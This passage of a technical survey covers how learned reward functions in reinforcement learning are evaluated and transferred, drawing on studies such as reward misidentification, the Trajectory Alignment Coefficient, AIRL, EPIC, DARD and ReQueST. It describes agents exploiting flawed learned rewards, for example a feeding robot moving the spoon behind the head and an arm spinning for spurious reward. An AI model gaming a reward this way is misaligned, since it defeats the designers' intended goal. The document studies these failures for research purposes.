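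The ratio is misleading when returns are negative. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm should touch a target, the same study reports returns of −30.6 for the learned reward and −3.5 for the true one. The ratio is 8.8, a high score, even though the arm did much worse with the learned reward. Shin and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a random policy to 0 and the true reward to 100.

A low score may also come from the policy's training instead of the reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear case in HalfCheetah. With 52,326 comparisons, the normalised return was only 0.36. The learned reward totalled 816 for the policy trained on the true reward and 191 for the one trained on the learned reward. It therefore ranked the two policies correctly, but reinforcement learning had failed to find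 the better one. With 780 comparisons, the normalised return was higher, at 0.47, even though the learned reward was worse and gave the higher total to the worse policy.

Training a policy for every candidate reward is also slow. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) adds that designers who judge rewards this way can overfit them to one algorithm or one version of the environment.

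### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Their alternative compares two rankings of the same trajectories, one by a person and one by the return that the reward function assigns. In simulation, the true reward can take the person's place. The coefficient is a standard measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau-b:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and *Q* is the number in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

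Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car:

| Behaviour | Return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives safely with probability 0.9, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The risky behaviour is a mixture of two trajectories, which the coefficient allows. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five of them and disagree only on whether taking the risk is better than staying parked. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67.

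If the penalty for a crash were 90 instead of 50, the risky behaviour would have an expected return of 0 and tie with parking. Then *P* = 5, *Q* = 0 and *X*₀ = 1, so the coefficient would be 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. With a penalty of 100, the two rankings would agree completely.

The one disputed pair determines whether the car accepts a 10% chance of a crash, but it has the same weight in the score as every other pair. A reward whose only error was ranking parking above safe driving would also score 0.67, although at worst it would keep the car parked.

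When there are no ties, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus 1, here 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.67. On the same pairs it therefore carries the same information as accuracy. Its practical advantage comes from comparing whole trajectories that start from the same distribution of states. Designers often add a *shaping* term to speed up learning,

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where Φ assigns a number to each state. Over an unlimited trajectory, all the Φ terms cancel except the one for the starting state. Every expected return shifts by the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. In a short segment the term for the last state remains too, so shaping can change a reward's accuracy on segments without changing which policy is best.

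The choice of trajectories matters as much as the formula. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their small test task, 12 such trajectories gave coefficients that correlated highly with those from 1,200. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used 500 trajectories from agents being trained on the true reward. These trajectories may not include the behaviour that a flawed reward would produce.

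### Tests with practitioners

For the 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of ready-made reward functions. In the task, an agent on a four-by-four grid should spend as little time hungry as possible, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked from best to worst and had to pick the reward function that fitted the ranking. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen function trained better policies, averaged over three learning algorithms.

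Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Their reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.2 with the reward functions alone to 2.0 with the coefficient and 1.8 with the coefficient and chart. They took less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ranking came from the task's own score, so the study did not test how the coefficient works with an expert who is unsure or inconsistent.

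Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In the 2026 study, 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a craft should land between two flags. One author had compared 148 pairs of clips. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when participants could see the coefficient and 20% when they could not. The task's default reward achieved 100%. The group without the coefficient had only five members, and its mean and standard error were both 0.20, which is consistent with one complete success and four complete failures.

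### High accuracy, poor behaviour

Tien and colleagues tested reward learning under favourable conditions, with a simulated teacher that made no errors and a reward model that received all the information the true reward depends on. They used Reacher and two Assistive Gym tasks, in which a robot arm feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

To produce varied behaviour, the researchers took an expert policy and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair of trajectories, which gave 52,326 preferences from only 324 examples of behaviour. They then trained policies for a million steps on the learned and the true reward, with three runs of each. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward first, then the one trained on the true reward.

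| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Total learned reward | 45.0, 3.4 | 277.2, 124.0 | 16.6, 10.3 |
| Total true reward | −42.7, −5.6 | −27.4, 128.9 | −47.2, 248.4 |
| Success | 10%, 83% | 60%, 99% | 1%, 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the poor policy trained on it a higher total than the good policy. So, unlike in HalfCheetah, the reinforcement learning had worked and the reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*. The coefficient would not have revealed it either, since it would have been 0.93, 0.95 and 0.86 on the same test pairs, assuming no ties.

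The feeding robot shows how this happens. Let *d* be the spoon's front-to-back position in centimetres relative to the mouth, negative in front of it and positive behind it. The distance term in a correct reward is −|*d*|, which is highest at the mouth. But nearly all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where *d* and −|*d*| are equal. The model learned something close to *d*, which keeps rising beyond the mouth. The robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

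The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but high reward and high joint speed happened to be slightly correlated in the training data, so the model gave a little credit for speed. Spinning took joint speed far beyond its usual range, and this small error grew large enough to outweigh everything else in the predicted reward. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

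More comparisons did not reliably improve the policies. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, the largest dataset gave the highest test accuracy but the lowest true return. Larger reward models did not consistently help either.

Reward learning worked better in HalfCheetah with larger datasets, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the task's simple reward. That reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as an input. Tests on the standard running tasks may therefore miss a fault that appears when a robot has to touch a person.

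### How training leaves the data

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what it was fitted to, but reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the model overestimates the reward for some unfamiliar behaviour, training will tend to find that behaviour. Test pairs drawn from the original recordings cannot expose the error because they don't include the behaviour.

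*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that sampling-based control also exploits rewards learned from human preferences, even though it has no trained policy. This type of controller tries out many possible action sequences before each move.

Tien and colleagues measured the drift by training a classifier to distinguish the steps used for reward learning from the steps taken by the final policy. They used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They then varied the conditions one at a time.

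*Distractor features* are inputs that the true reward does not depend on, such as Reacher's joint speeds. Removing them greatly improved Reacher's policy, and performance worsened almost in proportion to the number left in. In the scratching task, removing them reduced the divergence from 18.7 to 8.6. It did not help with feeding, because the true reward does depend on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, and the model had learned the wrong relationship between the two. Scratching remained poor until the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched correctly. A correct scratch requires contact, movement and limited force together, and the network did not learn this combination from the separate measurements.

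Noise in the teachers' answers lowered the policies' performance without lowering test accuracy. Rewards learned from the Stoc and Skip teachers were at least as accurate as those learned from the error-free teacher, but led to far worse policies. In one set of tests, fewer than 3% of Stoc's labels were wrong. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for Skip on Quadruped-walk, where it led to better results than perfect labels. In their experiment, the agent kept supplying new behaviour for comparison. With fixed recordings, discarding pairs in which both trajectories are bad may remove the evidence of what to avoid.

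*Hidden state* hurt performance the most. When the feeding robot's reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%, and the divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7. (The 97% presumably comes from a different configuration than the 60% in the main experiment.) A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. A robot's sensors may therefore be sufficient for doing a task but not for learning its reward.

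### Low error does not guarantee low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues examined how far a small error in the learned reward on the data limits a policy's regret. They define regret as the gap between the policy's true return and the best possible one, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. The error is the average gap between the learned and true rewards over the data, divided by the true reward's range.

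For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they proved that a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret if the data include every state and action. But how small the error must be depends on how rare the rarest state and action are in the data. For any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a learned reward to stay within that error and still have an optimal policy with high regret. This is possible whenever the states and actions of some bad policy make up a smaller share of the data than the error allowed.

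Suppose steps with the spoon behind the head make up 0.5% of the data. Giving all of them the highest possible reward adds at most 0.005 to the average error. A team that accepts an error of 0.01 cannot rule out such a reward, which would make keeping the spoon behind the head optimal. The theorem covers the worst case, not how often training produces such a reward. The researchers found similar problems when training also penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

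Collecting more answers from the same distribution may not solve the problem. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only in the directions that the comparisons cover well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao constructed a choice among four actions in which picking the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected.

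A pessimistic version succeeds in the same example. It scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the teacher's answers, which penalizes policies for taking actions that the teacher rarely compared. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* comparisons. This guarantee holds only if the data cover the best policy's actions well. For neural networks, only approximations of the method are practical.

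### Remedies and how far they help

One such approximation is to penalise the policy for leaving the training data. Tien and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the estimated KL divergence from the learned reward, and results became worse. The classifier they used for the estimate stayed fixed during training, so the policy could exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.

They also tried collecting new preferences during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and continued training both the reward and the policy. Accuracy stayed high, but the policies still performed poorly. The researchers call this test preliminary, and ten trajectories per round may be too few. Still, the result shows that new comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, the standard defence since 2017,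 do not always correct a wrong reward.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to choose better questions from fixed recordings. They built six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Still water usually means the agent has reached the goal and stopped, but it could also have stopped somewhere else. In others, the goal is in its usual place in 90% of training environments but can be elsewhere in the test.

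Their method selects the trajectory whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, then uses a few comparisons to insert it into an ordered list. Placing it among 16 trajectories takes about four questions, and its position implies how it compares with each of the 16. With the same number of questions, the average return on a task with lava was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method, mainly because fewer runs learned the false goal. There were only five runs per task, and the researchers consider the statistical evidence fairly weak. All methods did poorly when the agent had to find a particular door. One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory and so produce many wrong labels, and the tests used little noise.

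Another option is to ask people for their reasons. If the preferred box is always large and red and the rejected one small and blue, comparisons alone cannot show whether size or colour matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a stated reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", into a vector. It splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that vector and a remainder, and trains the reward so that the first part explains the preference. When the test conditions changed, accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the other methods, and policies on new tasks did up to twice as well. The method would probably help the feeding robot less, because "the spoon is closer to the mouth" identifies the right quantity but does not show that its sign should be ignored.

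Muslimani and colleagues (2026) instead changed how the reward model learns from wrong predictions, by training it on a smooth version of the coefficient:

$$\text{loss}=1-\text{mean}\left[y\tanh\left(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\right)\right]$$

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are the learned returns, *y* is 1 if the teacher preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets the sensitivity. If the model wrongly favours a trajectory by 10 points and α is 1, this loss is almost 2 and can hardly rise further. The cross-entropy loss is about 10 and keeps growing with the error, so a few mistaken answers can dominate training. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new loss gave an average lap of 270.7 seconds, against 277.7 with cross-entropy. On Hopper, it raised the average return only from 991 to 1,011, a difference that could easily be chance.

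## Reusing a learned reward when the dynamics change

A policy may fail when a motor weakens or a wall moves, because its actions suit the old conditions. A reward describes the goal, so in principle it can still be used after such a change. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give this as an advantage of learning a reward over copying behaviour. The argument holds for the true reward, but a learned reward may guide behaviour well only in the environment that supplied its training data.

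*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If a change in the dynamics makes A unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Training a policy in the original environment and scoring it would not reveal this error.

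### Potential-based shaping

The best-known difference between rewards that leaves behaviour unchanged is the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is called the *potential*. Over T steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between cancels out, because it is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If γ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as T grows. (Where episodes end, Φ must be zero in the final state.) That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy stays optimal whatever the dynamics. As Gleave and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other added term changes the optimal behaviour for some combination of reward and dynamics.

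The cancellation works only if the term uses the state that the agent actually reaches. Many reward models receive just the state and the action. In a deterministic environment such a model can still contain a shaping term, because the action determines the next state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this reward as

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(T(s,a))-\Phi(s)$$

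where T(s, a) is the next state under the training dynamics. When the dynamics change, the T inside the learned reward stays the same.

Take a corridor of three cells with the goal in cell 3. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins in cell 3 and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The agent can press "left" or "right", and stays where it is if it runs into a wall. The best possible return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from cell 3, 9 from cell 2 and 8.1 from cell 1. Suppose the learned reward contains a shaping term with these three values as the potential. Pressing "left" in cell 2 then earns 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. Now suppose someone wires the controls the wrong way round:

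| Cell | Action | Learned reward | Next cell in training | Next cell after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | −0.81 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | left | −1.71 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | left | −0.90 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The learned reward penalises "left" everywhere and never penalises "right". An agent trained on it after the rewiring keeps pressing "right" and ends up in cell 1. Its true return from cell 2 is 0, when 9 was possible. A copied policy would have done the same, because this reward records the old policy's choices. If the reward model had received the actual next cell, pressing "left" in cell 2 would have earned 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and pressing "right" −1.71, so the reward would have correctly favoured "left" under the new controls.

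### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues tried to separate the goal from the shaping. Their method, AIRL, learns from expert demonstrations and uses no preferences. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

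where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses the action. If *f* were an unrestricted function of state and action, it would converge to the expert's *advantage function*, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. That is the kind of reward in the corridor table. With the restriction, *h* can absorb the shaping, and engineers keep only *g* for use elsewhere.

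Fu and colleagues proved that *g* then equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the current state, and chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The corridor meets this last condition, but a chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square does not, because no square leads to both a black and a white square in one move.

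In the first transfer test, an agent had to go through an opening on the left of a wall to reach a target, and the researchers then moved the opening to the right. After the change, only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the target consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action led new agents back along the old path, which was now blocked. The second test used a simulated four-legged ant. The researchers learned the reward from a healthy ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body and crawled on the hind legs, averaging a score of 130.3 over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, and a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8. The learned reward therefore transferred much better than the policy, but reached only 41% of the score obtained with the true reward.

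Restricting the reward to states also has drawbacks. On HalfCheetah with unchanged dynamics, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 without the restriction. A state-only reward cannot directly penalise an action such as a large dose or hard braking unless the state records it.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, also learn from demonstrations but allow the reward to depend on actions. They encode states and actions so that the code contains as little information as possible about the next state, which makes it hard for the reward to include a hidden shaping term. They also average classifiers from different stages of training, because adversarial methods always train the classifier against the agent's latest policy. The final classifier may become inaccurate on earlier, less skilled policies, so it can mislead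 an agent that starts from scratch. On four MuJoCo tasks with altered dynamics, their rewards led to higher returns than those of other adversarial methods.

Gleave and colleagues found this second weakness when they retested AIRL on the maze with the movable wall. They also learned one reward from preferences supplied by a program and another by fitting a network directly to the true reward. They then trained agents from scratch on each reward. The table gives average true returns over nine runs.

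| Reward | Original maze | Maze with moved wall |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted directly to the true reward | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's rewards failed even in the original maze, although the policies trained alongside them had scored −5.4 and −5.1 there. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, had succeeded with AIRL on the same kind of maze. The two groups used different learning algorithms, and Gleave and colleagues relied on an existing implementation of AIRL, so the failure may not be inherent in AIRL itself.

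The reward learned from preferences did as well as the true reward after the wall had moved. This is direct evidence that such a reward can still work when the dynamics change, but the conditions were favorable. The task was a point moving to a target, and the training data came to 5 million steps, enough for half a million pairs of five-step segments. McKinney and colleagues froze HalfCheetah rewards learned from far fewer comparisons, and new agents trained on them sometimes failed even though the dynamics had not changed.

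### What comparisons can settle and demonstrations cannot

The difference between preferences and demonstrations in the maze has a theoretical basis. An expert in the corridor always presses "right", which fits both the true reward and the shaped one. If a teacher instead compares staying in cell 3 with moving from cell 1 to cell 2, the true rewards are 1 and 0, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.73 that the teacher prefers staying. The shaped reward is 0 for both steps, which gives a probability of 0.5, so with enough answers the learner could reject the shaped reward.

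Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined. Demonstrations from an expert who sometimes chooses worse actions, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are, leave undetermined both shaping and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Suppose a vehicle taking a certain bend stays on the road half the time, for a reward of 0, and otherwise slides into a ditch, for −10. The average reward is −5. Swapping the two rewards gives the same average, so the expert would drive the same way. If better tyres cut the chance of sliding to 10%, the average rises to −1 under the true rewards but falls to −9 under the swapped ones.

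Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can be total. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, for any average value one chooses, there is a reward function that has that average and fits the demonstrations perfectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the result and concludes that such data cannot guarantee transfer. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

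Comparisons of segments avoid this problem, because the teacher sees whether the vehicle ended up in the ditch. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the segments can have any length, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that is possible in training, but not of any other transition. If a new robot can jump a gap that the old one could not, the comparisons do not constrain the reward that the network gives for jumping. Restricting the comparisons leaves more undetermined. Comparing only whole trajectories from the usual starting states leaves some shaping undetermined, and comparing only segments of equal length leaves the reward's zero point undetermined.

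The result also assumes that teachers judge a segment by the rewards earned within it, but people often seem to judge by regret instead. If we ignore discounting, the negative of a segment's regret equals its total reward plus V\*(s_end) − V\*(s_start). This added difference is a shaping term whose potential is V\*, the best achievable return from a state. A learner that treats regret-based answers as judgements of reward would therefore tend to learn the reward in the corridor table, which fails when the controls change. This follows from the formulas and is not an experimental finding. *REED* might run a similar risk because it builds predictions of the next state into the reward model. Its tests of reused rewards kept the dynamics unchanged, so they don't rule this out.

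A learned reward has a good chance of still working when the dynamics change if it depends on outcomes rather than on the actions that used to produce them, and if the teacher has judged the transitions that are common under the new dynamics. It must also be able to train an agent from scratch.

### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

Training a policy in every environment where an engineer might use a reward is slow, and testing it there may be dangerous. Gleave and colleagues proposed measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true one directly. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping from each reward:

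$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,m(s')-\gamma M$$

Here *m*(x) is the average reward for moving from state x to a randomly drawn state by a randomly drawn action, and *M* is the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. If R contains a shaping term, *m*(s) cancels the potential of s, γ*m*(s′) cancels that of s′, and the last term removes what remains. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

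$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. In one example on a three-by-three grid, the first reward penalises leaving a path, and the second has a cliff beside the same path. If every move succeeds, both have the same best policy, so running policies would suggest that they are equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for the second reward keeps away from the edge. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27.

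EPIC also gives a guarantee for dynamics that nobody has tested. The true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and *K* grows as the transitions used for the comparison cover the policies' behaviour less well. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and *K* = 1, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16 times the reward's size.

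In the maze experiment, the distances from the true reward were 0.03 for the directly fitted reward, 0.06 for the one learned from preferences, and 0.40 and 0.89 for the two AIRL rewards. Only the first two trained good policies in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to produce a misleadingly low distance, with a false goal on the far side of the wall. The distance was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, which almost never came near the false goal, and 0.40 on a mix of expert and random behaviour. The distance can therefore miss errors in places that the data do not cover, as accuracy can in cases of reward misidentification.

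### Impossible transitions, and DARD

EPIC samples the next state independently of the current one, so it evaluates the reward for moving between any two states, even if no action connects them. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in another environment. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward has not been trained on transitions that never occur in its data, such as a robot teleporting across a room. Its values for these transitions are arbitrary and can dominate the distance.

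Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a transition model to draw next states that can actually occur:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-n(s)+\gamma\,n(s')-\gamma N(s,s')$$

Here *n*(x) is the average reward for taking a random action in state x and moving to a state the model predicts. *N*(s, s′) is the average reward for moving from a state the model predicts after s to one it predicts after s′. The terms again cancel any shaping. Only *N*(s, s′) can involve slightly unrealistic transitions, because the model predicts the second state from s′ rather than from the first state. The distance is then calculated from the correlation, as in EPIC.

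Wulfe and colleagues tested the measure on a navigation task with bouncing balls as obstacles and on the Reacher arm. They trained policies on two rewards, one fitted directly to a shaped version of the true reward and the other learned from preferences. The distances below use transitions from random behaviour, and all figures are averages of five runs.

| Task and learned reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of the policy |
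|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, fitted directly | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, fitted directly | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

On the balls task, EPIC placed both learned rewards almost as far from the true reward as an uncorrelated one would be, although both trained good policies. On Reacher, it ranked the two in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly on both tasks, and still did so with expert transitions or a learned transition model. But its distances on Reacher differ by only 0.014, while the returns differ by a factor of 2.5. An engineer could use DARD to choose between these rewards, but could not have predicted from the second reward's distance of 0.064 that its policy would be poor.

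DARD is also unsuitable when all reachable next states have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves very little in each time step, because noise in the reward model outweighs the real differences. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same, so it lacks the protection against new dynamics that EPIC was meant to provide. One could give DARD a model of the new environment, but the reward model might not have been trained on the transitions that the environment model predicts.

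### Learning under several dynamics

Another approach is to vary the dynamics while learning the reward. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose in which of several environments an expert demonstrates the task. It first cycles through all of them, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested this on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then measured its worst loss of return over 1,000 new dynamics. The first column shows results when the ten training environments all differed strongly from one another, and the second when some were similar and others isolated.

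| Method | Loss × 100, evenly diverse | Loss × 100, unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the learner throughout | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, all environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy. When the environments were evenly diverse, demonstrations in each of them in turn were enough to give the reward a clear advantage. When they were unevenly diverse, cycling through them did hardly better than the copied policy, and the reward had a clear advantage only when the learner chose the environments. The top row omits the initial cycle, which turned out to be unnecessary. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, the same version needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with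 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal, where the expert's random wandering showed that all the ordinary cells were equally good.

The researchers also proved that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it. Their theory covers finite environments and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

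In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers already have some recorded transitions from the new environment. If engineers estimate the reward from the old demonstrations and freeze it before solving the new task, errors in the estimate pass directly into the new policy's values. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, and prove that this removes the direct effect of one source of error, though sampling error remains. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

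*CRED* (Tung, Kumar et al., 2026) applies the idea of varying the environment to preference learning. The program keeps a range of plausible rewards and works out the best trajectory for each. It then searches for an environment in which comparing two of these trajectories would be most informative, and asks the teacher to compare them. It can change the wind for a lunar lander, the objects on a table for a robot arm, and the street surfaces for a delivery robot. With ten simulated users per task, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively. A version that kept the environment fixed was less accurate or learned more slowly.

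In a study in which 25 people answered six questions per task, the median correlation was 0.97 for the arm and 0.78 for the delivery robot. A method that always used the same environment reached 0.51 and 0.38. To be able to calculate these scores, the researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports that the rewards also generalised to new grid worlds and street maps better than those of older methods.

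The reward in *CRED* is a weighted sum of a few outcomes that the designers chose, such as the distance travelled over grass. It therefore cannot include a shaping term that depends on the robot's joint commands, and six answers can narrow it down considerably because it has only four or five weights. A neural network trained to predict reward from raw states and actions can learn such a term, and it needs more answers because it has many more weights.

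## Learning the reward inside a learned simulator

*CRED* can change the wind or the street surface because its simulator has settings for them. Many machines have no good simulator, and an untrained agent practising on the machine itself could hurt someone. One way around both problems is to fit a model of the dynamics to recordings of people operating the machine safely. This *learned simulator*, or world model, is used to generate clips of behaviour that never took place. People judge the clips, and a reward model learns from their answers. Because the agent practises only inside the learned simulator, its crashes hurt no one. In a related method, EARS, people give preferences over imagined feature values instead of imagined behaviour.

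Most of these systems act by *model predictive control* instead of training a policy. The controller tries many action sequences in the learned simulator, scores each with the learned reward, and carries out the first few actions of the best one. Then it plans again from the new state. The learned dynamics and reward must therefore both remain accurate outside the simulator.

In all the experiments below, the "real" environment where the agent finally acts is also a game or a simulated task. It has no worn brakes or passers-by, so a low accident count is evidence about the method but provides little evidence about any physical machine.

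### ReQueST and its synthetic questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced the approach as ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). Instead of waiting for the agent to do something worth asking about, the program searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where *J* measures how useful the question would be, *p*(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the learned simulator, and λ sets how much realism counts. In each round the program uses four versions of *J*:

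- Disagreement among several reward models, which finds behaviour they are unsure about.
- High predicted reward, which lets the user catch overrated behaviour before the agent acts on it.
- Low predicted reward, which adds dangerous states that are rare in ordinary recordings.
- Distance from the trajectories the user has already judged.

The user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. Reddy and colleagues used these labels for simplicity and note that comparisons could replace them.

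The two-dimensional test uses a square with a goal region in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. The agent starts near the goal during training, but afterwards it starts in the opposite corner and has to go round the trap. Two baselines were limited to questions about behaviour that began at the training start. They never learned about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The questions also exposed a reward hack. Early on, the reward model predicted that reward would keep rising beyond the goal, so the high-reward questions showed states in the far corner. After the user labelled those states neutral, later high-reward questions showed states clustered inside the goal.

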